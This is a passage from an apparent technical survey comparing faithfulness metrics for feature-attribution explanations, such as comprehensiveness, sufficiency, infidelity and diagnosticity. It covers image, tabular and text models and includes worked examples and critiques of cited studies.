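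DeepSHAP applies DeepLift with many reference inputs and takes much more computation. The two methods had very similar average results on all eight datasets, but these averages hid differences on individual images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored higher on 60% to 80% of images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10 there was little difference, and on the handwritten digits DeepLift scored higher on most images for almost every metric. The metrics mostly agreed within a dataset, but the better method changed from one dataset to another.

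The study also found what looks like a real disagreement between metrics about which methods are better. On the more complex images, some metrics, such as deletion, tended to favour methods that highlight scattered pixels, while others favoured methods that highlight broad regions. One of the metrics that favoured broad regions pastes a patch into the image to mislead the classifier, then checks whether the attribution covers the patch. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attribution may need different evaluations.

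In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined which attribution methods metrics agree on. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. It uses ordinary images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three models for each dataset. It contains about 327,000 attributions and 378,000 scores.

The study tested whether each method's ranks under different metrics varied less than random ranks would. Random ranks among 14 methods have a standard deviation of about 4. On ordinary images, the ranks of KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a relative of integrated gradients) passed this test in a large majority of cases. The ranks of occlusion, input times gradient, ScoreCAM and DeepLift passed in only about 27% of cases. The amount of disagreement between metrics hardly depended on the model or dataset.

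The 27% figure doesn't show how often erasure metrics disagree with each other, because it combines faithfulness with the stability and simplicity of explanations. The significance level was 0.1, so about 10% of cases would pass by chance. Each test also used only the metrics for one criterion, which gave it between three and 11 ranks, and a test with so few ranks can miss moderate agreement.

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately under many metrics, then reporting each method's average rank and the standard deviation of its ranks. The standard deviation distinguishes a method ranked 5, 5 and 5 from one ranked 1, 5 and 9, although both average 5. However, the average depends on which metrics are included. An average over five versions of deletion and one of sufficiency would mostly measure deletion.

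### A study on tables of data

Barr and colleagues tested directly whether the metrics rank methods alike, by correlating the metrics across methods. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each of one artificial and four public datasets, including loan applicant records and email word counts. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP, each with four choices of reference input, and added random scores. This gave 13 kinds of explanation to rank, plus the true contributions for the logistic regressions.

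They compared three metrics:

- Prediction gap: add random noise to the top k features and measure how much the output changes (higher is better).
- Area under the ablation curve: alter the features in order of importance and track the fall in the model's performance over the dataset.
- Bottleneck distance: compare the overall shape of a set of attributions with the shapes of the other sets, and favour the one with the smallest average distance.

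Barr and colleagues find "little consensus" in the rank correlations, whichever correlation statistic they use. But in their list of the top three explanations under each metric, the prediction gap and the ablation curve have the same three in the same order on all five datasets. Two unrelated rankings of 13 candidates would match this way on a single dataset once in 1,716 times. Only the bottleneck distance has a different top three.

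If the list is correct, the two metrics that alter the input agree about the best explanations and disagree mainly about the lower-ranked ones. But Barr and colleagues count 24 appearances of one choice of reference input among the top threes, while the list contains 26, so either the list or the count is wrong.

The bottleneck distance scores an explanation by how closely it resembles the other candidates, without running the model on altered inputs. Disagreement with it therefore isn't evidence against erasure metrics. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the candidates are poor, the top-scoring one will probably be poor too.

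Some of the disagreement on the logistic regressions may also come from ties. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP should give the same attributions for such a model when they use the same reference inputs. Any difference in their ranks is then due to sampling, so two metrics can easily order them differently.

One result does suggest real instability within a single metric. Barr and colleagues varied k for integrated gradients on the neural network, using the email data, which has 57 features. One reference input had the highest prediction gap up to k = 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third from 42 on. Correlating two metrics at one value of k could therefore give a different result than at another, and the same applies to removal thresholds for text.

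### Studies on text and documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters. BERT and RoBERTa used only the text and word order. LiLT also used the position of each word on the page, and LayoutLMv3 used the page image as well. The study covered eight datasets, 13 attribution methods and nine faithfulness metrics. For each dataset and model, it ranked the methods by their average score on each metric, then computed Spearman correlations between the metrics' rankings.

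| Metric | Correlation with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC, area between curves, sufficiency, faithfulness estimation, faithfulness correlation | strong with each other |
| Sensitivity-n | moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, and only with faithfulness estimation |
| Infidelity | none |
| Binary monotonicity | none |

The strong group is less varied than it looks, because one of its metrics is the difference between two others. The area between curves is the AOPC for erasing the most important words first, minus the AOPC for erasing the least important first. This study computes sufficiency by adding words back from most to least important, which tests the same partial inputs as erasing the least important first. The area between curves is therefore AOPC minus sufficiency, so some of its correlation with both follows from its definition.

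The agreement with faithfulness correlation is better evidence, because this metric doesn't erase words in the order the attribution ranks them and so could easily have ranked the methods differently. It erases random sets of words and tests whether sets with higher total attribution scores cause larger drops in the model's output.

The two metrics without any correlation, binary monotonicity and infidelity, did little to distinguish the methods. Binary monotonicity gives an explanation a 0 if the output dips even once, however slightly, as words are restored, and a 1 otherwise. Most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for these models.

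For infidelity, this conclusion applies to only one version of the metric. According to the formula in the paper, each perturbation replaces the whole input with a slightly noisy reference input. The metric then mainly tests whether the attribution scores add up to the total drop, and tests very little about individual words. Sensitivity-n uses the same squared error but erases random sets of 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, and it correlated moderately with the other metrics. So the perturbation is a more likely cause of the problem than the squared error.

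Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that the method they rank highest is right, because the metrics in this study use the same reference inputs as the attribution methods. Feature ablation, for instance, scores each word by how much the model's output drops when that word alone is replaced, and faithfulness estimation correlates attributions with the same drops. Feature ablation is therefore almost certain to do well on that metric, even if the replacement creates an unnatural input.

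Namazov and colleagues give a smaller, text-only example. They explained a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. The classifier's overall F1 score is 0.77. The table gives normalised scores for seven explanation methods, and higher is better. ISR, from Chrysostomou and Aletras, chooses a rationale separately for each text, and MaRC learns which parts of a text to mask.

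| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 |

MaRC ranks first by a wide margin on both metrics, partly because it is designed to search for rationales that are sufficient and comprehensive. Spearman's rho between the two columns is 0.76.

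Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank four of the 21 pairs of methods in opposite orders. In two of these pairs, random selection has higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients or attention but lower sufficiency. The sufficiency gap is only 0.01, so these pairs are closer to ties. In the other two, ISR has higher comprehensiveness than LIME and scaled attention but slightly lower sufficiency. This reversal is plausible because ISR chooses rationales by the effect of removing them, although the sufficiency gap of 0.03 is also small.

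The agreement disappears if the evaluator measures correct answers instead of the model's confidence. Namazov and colleagues also computed the F1 score with only the rationales and with the rationales removed. Across the nine methods they tested, Spearman's rho between the rankings from these two scores is 0.06. DeepLift ranks second when the classifier is given only the rationales (0.68) and last when it is given everything else (0.55, where lower is better). The test set has 334 cases, so each F1 score has a standard error of nearly 0.03, and many of the gaps between methods are no larger than that.

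The rationales also differ in length, which affects all four scores. MaRC selected about 519 tokens per case and ISR about 570, so length doesn't explain MaRC's lead over ISR. To control for length, Namazov and colleagues also ran the ROAR test, masking the same share of tokens for each method. On this test ISR did better than MaRC, and attention did best. But ROAR tests retrained classifiers, so the reversal between MaRC and ISR doesn't show that two tests of the original classifier conflict.

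### What carries over to text

Only the document and court studies here test erasure metrics on text. In both, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (or AOPC) rank methods in broadly similar orders when the evaluator averages confidence scores over a dataset. The court study has one classifier and one dataset, and two of the four models in the document study also use page layout. This is too little evidence to assume the same for a new model, let alone for a large language model that generates its answers.

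The low correlations from image studies aren't a reliable estimate for text, because replacing one pixel of a photograph usually changes very little, whereas deleting one word can reverse a prediction. Most of those correlations are also computed across inputs instead of methods. The formulas for alpha and averaging ranks apply to text too, because they depend only on the rankings.

Sun's comparison of span pairs with single tokens is probably the text equivalent of the contrast between broad regions and scattered pixels. The metrics' rankings are therefore likely to differ more when an evaluator compares methods that select whole phrases with methods that select separate words.

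### Separating reversals from ties and noise

A rank correlation treats every change of order equally. To find out which changes are real, the evaluator can look at each pair of methods and compute the average difference in score on the same texts, along with its standard error. There are three possible results:

- Agreement: both metrics show a clear difference in the same direction.
- Reversal: both show a clear difference, in opposite directions.
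- Undecided: at least one metric shows no clear difference.

In the invented example with four methods, comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different orders for A and B and for C and D. If every difference has a standard error of 0.01, differences above about 0.02 are large enough to distinguish from noise.

| Pair | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A leads by 0.01 | B leads by 0.03 | undecided |
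| C and D | C leads by 0.08 | D leads by 0.07 | reversal |

The other four pairs are clear agreements. Leaving out the undecided pair gives (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.60, compared with a tau of 0.33 for all six pairs. More texts might settle the order of A and B, but they are unlikely to remove the reversal between C and D. An undecided pair doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, because the test may have used too few texts.

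When an evaluator compares many pairs of methods, some will appear to differ by chance, so the evaluator should correct for the number of tests. Saifullah and colleagues first tested whether the methods differed at all under a given metric, then compared pairs with a stricter threshold. Many differences in rank were not significant, including nearly all those under infidelity and binary monotonicity. A correlation near zero with either of these metrics therefore comes from a lack of clear rankings, not from opposite ones.

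Noise also limits how high the correlation between two metrics can be. To estimate the limit, the evaluator can split the texts into two random halves and correlate each metric's ranking of the methods on one half with its own ranking on the other. Suppose this gives 0.70 for comprehensiveness and 0.60 for sufficiency. Even if both metrics measured the same property, the expected correlation between comprehensiveness on one half and sufficiency on the other would be only about √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.60 would therefore be close to full agreement, while 0.10 would suggest a real difference between the metrics.

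## Finding out why two metrics disagree

Two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders because they test different facts about the model, or only because the evaluator ran them with different settings. A short derivation helps separate these causes for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### When comprehensiveness and sufficiency must agree

Suppose a model's output is a starting value plus a separate effect for each token. Removing a rationale r lowers the output by the total effect of the tokens in r, and keeping only r lowers it by the total effect of all the other tokens. With sufficiency in difference form:

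comprehensiveness(r) + sufficiency(r) = p(x) − p(empty)

The right-hand side is the null difference without its floor, and it is the same for every rationale of a given text. If one rationale scores 0.10 higher than another on comprehensiveness, it scores 0.10 lower on sufficiency, where lower is better. The two metrics therefore rank all rationales of that text identically.

The same holds for averages over removal thresholds, as long as both metrics use the same thresholds and weights. For example, the perfect attributions for Edin and colleagues' two linear models have different scores, but the two metrics add up to 1.25 for each model (0.75 + 0.50 and 0.90 + 0.35). The total exceeds 1 because both averages include the step that erases everything. Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the attributions with the best deletion score also have the best insertion score if the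 replacement rule stays the same.

In a model of this kind, the two metrics can disagree only if the evaluator computes them differently:

- Different sizes: Suppose four tokens have effects of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0. Method A ranks the tokens worth 0.20 and 0 highest, and method B ranks those worth 0.15 and 0.10 highest. A has the better comprehensiveness for one token (0.20 against 0.15), but B has the better sufficiency for two (0.20 against 0.25).
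- Different replacement rules: A token's effect depends on what replaces it, so removing words by deletion in one test and by masking in the other can reverse a ranking.
- Floors and clipping: On a single text these only create ties, but they can reverse averages.

If both metrics score the same rationales, differences in rationale length don't cause a reversal by themselves, because longer rationales tend to do better on both.

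The next table shows a reversal caused by a floor. Both texts have a null difference of 0.40.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, text 1 | Comprehensiveness, text 2 | Mean | Mean with floor | Mean sufficiency, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

B is slightly better on both metrics until the floor hides A's negative score.

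### Redundant and joint evidence

If the evaluator has ruled out these differences, any remaining disagreement must come from interaction between tokens. The evaluator can measure it with one extra run of the model, on the empty input:

interaction(r) = comprehensiveness(r) + sufficiency(r) − (p(x) − p(empty))

A negative value indicates redundancy, where the rest of the text can partly replace the rationale, and a positive value indicates joint evidence, where the two have more effect together than separately.

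Suppose a classifier scores the review "Superb and moving, and never dull". Its score for "positive" starts at 0.50, rises by 0.20 if the text contains "superb" or "moving", and rises by another 0.20 if the text contains both "never" and "dull". The full text scores 0.90, so the null difference is 0.40.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, difference form | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
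| superb | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| never | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| superb, moving | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| never, dull | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| superb, never | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

"Never" has the better comprehensiveness and "superb" has the better sufficiency. Both results are correct. Removing "superb" barely changes the classifier's prediction because "moving" remains, and "never" does not support the prediction without "dull".

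The size of the interaction needed for a reversal follows from the definition. If rationale A leads on comprehensiveness and rationale B leads on sufficiency, then:

interaction(A) − interaction(B) = A's lead on comprehensiveness + B's lead on sufficiency

For "never" and "superb", both sides equal 0.40.

Only interactions between the rationale and the rest of the text count, so a rationale that contains both "superb" and "moving" has an interaction of zero even though the two words are redundant. Opposite interactions can also cancel, as they do for "superb, never". A value of zero therefore doesn't prove that the tokens act separately.

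*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly points out that a set of features can preserve the output without being necessary for it, because important features remain outside the set. The paper proposes searching for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary. In the film review, keeping only "superb, never, dull" holds the probability at 0.90, and removing "superb, moving, never" lowers it to 0.50. A set that does both needs all four words. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) also scores subsets instead of single features, to detect interactions.

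### Interactions caused by the probability scale

Some interactions arise only because probabilities can't exceed 1. A two-class logistic regression adds up evidence as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the words in a text add 6 to log-odds that start at zero, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.998. Half of that evidence raises it to 0.953. A rationale with half the evidence therefore has a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency of 0.045 each. Their sum, 0.09, is far below the null difference of 0.498, so the rationale looks redundant even though every word contributes separately to the log-odds.

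On a single text, this doesn't cause a reversal because both metrics improve as the rationale's total log-odds increase. But it can reverse an average. Suppose that in two such texts, method A finds all the evidence in one and none in the other, while method B finds half in each:

| Method | Mean comprehensiveness | Mean sufficiency, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.045 |

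Method A is better on comprehensiveness and method B is better on sufficiency, although the two metrics agree on each text. If the evaluator measures drops in log-odds instead of probability, the methods tie on both metrics.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a similar problem in a trained classifier. The study inserted five invented tokens into Portuguese training data. One token decided the class by itself, two were interchangeable, and the other two decided it only together. The study checked whether the interactions in each test text had the pattern expected for that text's type of evidence. For the interchangeable tokens, the expected pattern was a negative interaction at least half as large as the smaller of their separate effects.

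The expected pattern appeared in every test text with the interchangeable tokens, but in only 35% to 38% of those with the single decisive token and 3% to 6% of those with the joint pair. The single token pushed the probability so close to 1 that the test couldn't separate the token's own effect from its interactions. Each token in the joint pair had some effect alone, so the pair's effect wasn't purely joint. The study concludes that its test supports using interactions to explain redundant evidence, but not the other two types.

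### Three metrics with different winners

The four-feature proof by Shanklin and colleagues, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different attribution, relies on interactions like these. Before rescaling, the model's scores run from 0 to 20:

| Features switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
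| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| one or none | 0 |

The proof doesn't need the two remaining pairs. Infidelity here switches off one feature at a time and compares the drop with that feature's attribution score. The other two metrics use the two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, difference form (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Interaction |
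|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 13 |

The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The other two give feature 1 a score of 2, although switching it off causes a drop of 12. This one error accounts for 25 points of each one's infidelity. But single-feature drops are a poor guide to the drop from switching off two features together. Switching off feature 3 alone causes a drop of 2 and switching off feature 4 alone causes a drop of 1, while switching off both causes a drop of 19. This is why the third attribution has the best comprehensiveness.

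Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree only on the order of the second and third attributions. The third leads by 4 on comprehensiveness and the second leads by 1 on sufficiency. These leads add up to 5, which is the difference between the two attributions' interactions. The metrics can't disagree on the order of the first and third, because their top-two sets are opposite halves of the input, and the interaction between two halves is the same whichever one is the rationale.

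The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen.

### What each metric specifies

Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They call this description the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = aggregate of [assessment of the model's response] over the chosen comparisons

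They express eight metrics in this form, including these six:

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations | the output changes by the amount the attribution predicts | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | sets with higher total scores cause larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the rationale removed | the output falls | one comparison |
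| AOPC | top-ranked features removed at several thresholds | the output falls | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored at several thresholds | the output is high | weighted mean |

The other two metrics use the absolute change in output after perturbing either the top-ranked features or all the others. The direction of the change matters for comprehensiveness but not for these metrics. In the earlier film review, for example, "thin" has a comprehensiveness of −0.07 but an absolute change of 0.07, which counts as evidence that the word is important.

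Each version must rank explanations exactly as the original metric does, and the evaluator can't use the model's outputs to choose the comparisons. The framework doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, because they don't examine one fixed model.

Changing just one of the three choices can change a ranking. In the four-feature model, suppose the perturbations for infidelity switch off neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 1) instead of single features. The three attributions then score about 89, 113 and 107. The first is still the best, but the other two swap places.

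### Three readings of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics:

| Source | Example | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts of faithfulness | One person requires the explanation to match the model's internal computation, and another only requires that removing the marked features lowers the output | Argue about what faithfulness means |
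| Different specifications of one incomplete requirement | One evaluator tests whether the output depends on a rationale, and another tests whether the rationale is enough to produce it | Choose the specification that suits the use |
| Measurement error | Two procedures estimate the same average over altered inputs, and one is less accurate | Validate the procedures |

They argue that the second source best explains the differences between the eight metrics. All eight share a standard of accuracy, because they judge explanations by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But they define different quantities, and these would still differ if each were computed perfectly.

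Even without the framework, an evaluator has to know what an explanation means before checking whether it is accurate. A list of scores could be meant to predict how much the output will change, to rank the features or to select the most important ones. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which meaning applies.

The argument against rival concepts is partly built into the framework, which admits only metrics that use model outputs and so excludes any based on internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metrics they consider.

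Shanklin and colleagues' case against measurement error is also incomplete. Two instruments can respond to different quantities and still measure the same thing, as mercury and electronic thermometers both measure temperature. The four-feature proof is stronger evidence because its scores are exact, so its reversals can't come from noise. They accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could belong to either the specification or the measurement.

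### Evidence that metrics are unreliable

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) are more pessimistic in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They tested four metrics on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes/no rules. They could read off the pixels a tree used for an image, so they treated this explanation as perfect and expected every metric to give it a perfect score.

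They trained one tree on images of simple shapes against a black background and another on shapes against textured backgrounds. Each dataset had 50,000 training images and 2,000 test images. These are the average scores:

| Metric | Score expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
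| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use, and suggest unfamiliar inputs as a cause. An image with some pixels replaced by black is less unusual if its background was already black.

But the linear models of Edin and colleagues show that a perfect explanation needn't have an AOPC of 1. The same is true here. An image with one circle and no other shapes has a target value of 0.5, so an average drop of 1 would require an average prediction of about −0.5 across the altered images.

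The explanations may not be perfect for the other metrics either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weight each pixel by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are where the tree tests that pixel. This weight doesn't measure how much the pixel changes the output for a particular image. Changing a pixel tested near the top of the tree can also send the image down a different branch, where other pixels matter, and no list of separate pixel scores can predict all such changes.

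Another problem with the comparison between backgrounds is that it changes the tree as well as the images. AOPC rises slightly on the textured images, although the paper describes all four metrics as doing worse.

The study is good evidence against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of faithfulness. It is weaker evidence on whether metrics can rank explanations, because it tests only one explanation per image, without comparing it to a worse one. It also doesn't test ERASER's comprehensiveness or sufficiency metrics.

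*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) gives clearer evidence of measurement error. It compared four variants of integrated gradients on images, removing either the most or the least important pixels first and retraining the classifier. When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, one variant ranked best under one removal order and worst under the other. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.33.

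The two rankings became identical under the replacement rule used in ROAD. This suggests that the original reversal came largely from clues left by the fixed value. The new rule could still favour the wrong methods, since smooth attributions also tend to do well on ROAD.

Such a reversal can also be justified. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of two attributions for a photograph of a ship. One spreads its high scores so that the marked and unmarked areas both contain parts of every object, and removing either area leaves enough information to recognise the ship. The other marks whole parts, such as the ship's outline, so removing the marked area does much more damage. The second attribution therefore does better when the important pixels are removed first, and the first can do better when the unimportant pixels are removed first. This reversal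 comes from redundancy in the image, so a better replacement rule shouldn't remove it.

Both explanations therefore have some support, and a single reversal can have both causes. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is useful, but researchers should also report the settings so that readers can tell a difference in specification from a difference in procedure.

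### Reasons for denying credit

How an explanation will be used can settle some choices, as Shanklin and colleagues show with an example from US credit law, which requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a denial. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then reporting the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law's purpose supports a reference close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short. That purpose doesn't settle how to handle interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so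 a notice with two reasons leaves both out, even though correcting either would reduce the log-odds by 4. Reporting the effect of correcting each factor alone would fix this case, but it would miss a penalty that remains until two factors are both corrected.

### Finding the cause of a reversal

Once the evaluator has confirmed that a reversal is larger than the noise, the following checks can narrow down its cause. The change made in each check should stay in place for the later checks, because a reversal may have more than one cause.

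1. Make the sizes equal. Score both metrics on the same rationales, with the same number of tokens for each method. If one method selects phrases and another selects single words, also compare versions with the same kind of unit.
2. Use the same replacement rule in both tests, then repeat both with a second rule. If the reversal appears under only one rule, the rule is part of the cause.
3. Use the same thresholds and weights, and look at the scores for each threshold separately. Remove floors and clipping, and repeat the calculation with log-odds.
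4. If the reversal remains, compute the interaction for each text and inspect the texts where the two methods differ most.

The second step matters in recent work on language models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a financial adviser for a client or rate the risk of a prompt, and to name the three features that mattered most. The researchers scored each feature by how often changing it changed the decision (necessity) and how often keeping it while removing the others preserved the decision (sufficiency). Across eight models and reasoning settings, the average Spearman correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for the adviser task and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the risk task.

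In the adviser task, the necessity test replaced a feature with a contrasting value, while the sufficiency test replaced the other 17 features with "unknown". In the risk task, both tests deleted text. The different replacement rules may explain some of the lower agreement on advisers, although the tasks differ in other ways too. Pawar and colleagues repeated the necessity test with "unknown" on two models. Average scores still fell from the first-named feature to the third, but this doesn't show whether the order stayed the same for individual clients. Noise could also lower the correlations, because each ranking has only three features and each score comes from at most three runs.

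If two metrics rank methods in opposite orders under one replacement rule but agree under another, the evaluator still has to decide which rule is better. Combining the metrics doesn't avoid this decision. Picard and colleagues tested the difference between the insertion and deletion scores on 12 attribution methods with 10 replacement rules, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the rule.

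This invented example shows how the checks might work for two methods, A and B, with a standard error of 0.01 for each lead:

| Settings | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A leads by 0.09 | B leads by 0.08 |
| Same sizes | A leads by 0.09 | B leads by 0.06 |
| Same replacement rule as well | A leads by 0.06 | B leads by 0.04 |
| Same thresholds as well, without floors | A leads by 0.05 | B leads by 0.03 |

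The settings explain more than half of B's original lead on sufficiency, but the two metrics still rank A and B in opposite orders. The average interaction must therefore be 0.08 higher for A's rationales than for B's. If it is 0.02 for A and −0.06 for B, then B mostly selects words that support the prediction but have substitutes elsewhere in the text, while A selects words that the rest of the text can't replace.

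## Choosing metrics by testing them

If two metrics still disagree after the evaluator has matched their settings, the evaluator can test which one better identifies faithful explanations. Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained language model's output, so these tests have to be indirect. The most common one checks whether a metric gives real explanations better scores than random ones.

### Diagnosticity

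Chan and colleagues introduced this test in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They had found conflicts like the one over the film-review sentence, where LIME ranked last by one metric and first by another. For two explanations u and v of the same output, they define:

diagnosticity = probability that the metric rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v

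To estimate it, they take u from an attribution method and make v by giving each token a random score. They presume that u is more faithful because random scores don't depend on the model. They also prove that a few mistakes have little effect on the estimate. If u is actually less faithful than v in 5% of pairs, the estimate is off by at most five percentage points.

The study used SST, IMDB and AG News with two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network (CNN), and 8,000 pairs for each combination. The attributions came from LIME, word omission (the drop when one token is removed), saliency maps and integrated gradients. The table gives average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of model runs needed to score one explanation.

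| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Share of tokens erased before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Correlation between attribution and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Flip after erasing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and speed is a large part of the case for them. Monotonicity, measured here as a correlation instead of a yes/no test, trails sufficiency by less than 0.3 points on both models. Monotonicity and comprehensiveness each have the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and model. But monotonicity requires one model run per token, or 193 for an average IMDB review.

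### How ties lower diagnosticity

The top-token flip's diagnosticity is only 8.1% largely because diagnosticity counts ties as failures. An explanation scores 1 if erasing its top token changes the predicted class and 0 if it doesn't, and most pairs tie at 0. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the metric usually favours random explanations. Chan and colleagues estimate that the metric is indifferent to up to 86% of explanations.

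Flip rates from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show how large the effect can be. For a RoBERTa classifier on SST, erasing LIME's top word changed the prediction in 25.5% of texts, and erasing the top word of a random explanation changed it in 3.4%. If the two events are independent, the possible results for a pair are:

- LIME wins: 0.255 × 0.966 = 24.6%
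- random wins: 0.034 × 0.745 = 2.5%
- tie: the remaining 73%

Diagnosticity would be only 24.6%, although the metric ranks LIME higher in 91% of untied pairs. Counting each tie as half a win would raise the result to 61%. The metric usually cannot distinguish between two explanations of a single text, but it may still distinguish between methods over a large dataset. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would show this.

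The share of tokens erased before the model's decision flips has a related problem. If the model predicts the same class for an empty input as for the full text, the decision may never flip, and both explanations then get the worst score.

### A second study with results below 50%

Zhao and Aletras used the same test in 2023 on normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with their soft versions, which mask tokens at random according to their attribution scores. The table gives diagnosticity for each dataset:

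| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 40.9% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 46.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 31.5% | 62.8% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| AG News | 41.6% | 64.9% | 38.5% | 29.4% |
| MultiRC | 43.4% | 40.6% | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Average | 39.4% | 52.9% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The datasets can't be the main reason for the low results. Both studies tested BERT on SST and AG News, where Chan and colleagues measured a diagnosticity for comprehensiveness of 75.4% and 74.2%, respectively.

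The choice of attribution methods explains part of the gap. Zhao and Aletras used attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. They left out LIME and word omission, which work by erasing words and so tend to do well on erasure metrics. The earlier study included both, but they were only two of its six versions. The other four were two versions each of saliency maps and integrated gradients. If every version was equally common and LIME and word omission won every comparison on SST, the other four must still have won (75.4 − 33.3) / 66.7 = 63% of theirs.

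The formulas also differ in that the floors in the normalised scores can create ties. Zhao and Aletras report only the share of wins, so a result of 39% could mean 39% wins, 39% losses and 22% ties, which is what chance would produce. The 39% therefore doesn't show that comprehensiveness favours random explanations.

The soft metrics did better on average, but not reliably. Across four datasets, five attribution methods and two metrics, the soft version had the higher diagnosticity in 28 of 40 comparisons. Its diagnosticity was above 50% in 20 comparisons, compared with three for the ordinary version. In the table, the exceptions are soft comprehensiveness on MultiRC and soft sufficiency on AG News, although Zhao and Aletras's text swaps the two datasets.

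On AG News, diagnosticity also varies suspiciously little across the five attribution methods, from 64.0% to 65.8% for soft comprehensiveness and from 28.3% to 30.2% for soft sufficiency. Methods this different are unlikely to be equally faithful, so the soft metrics may depend on something the methods share, such as how their scores are distributed.

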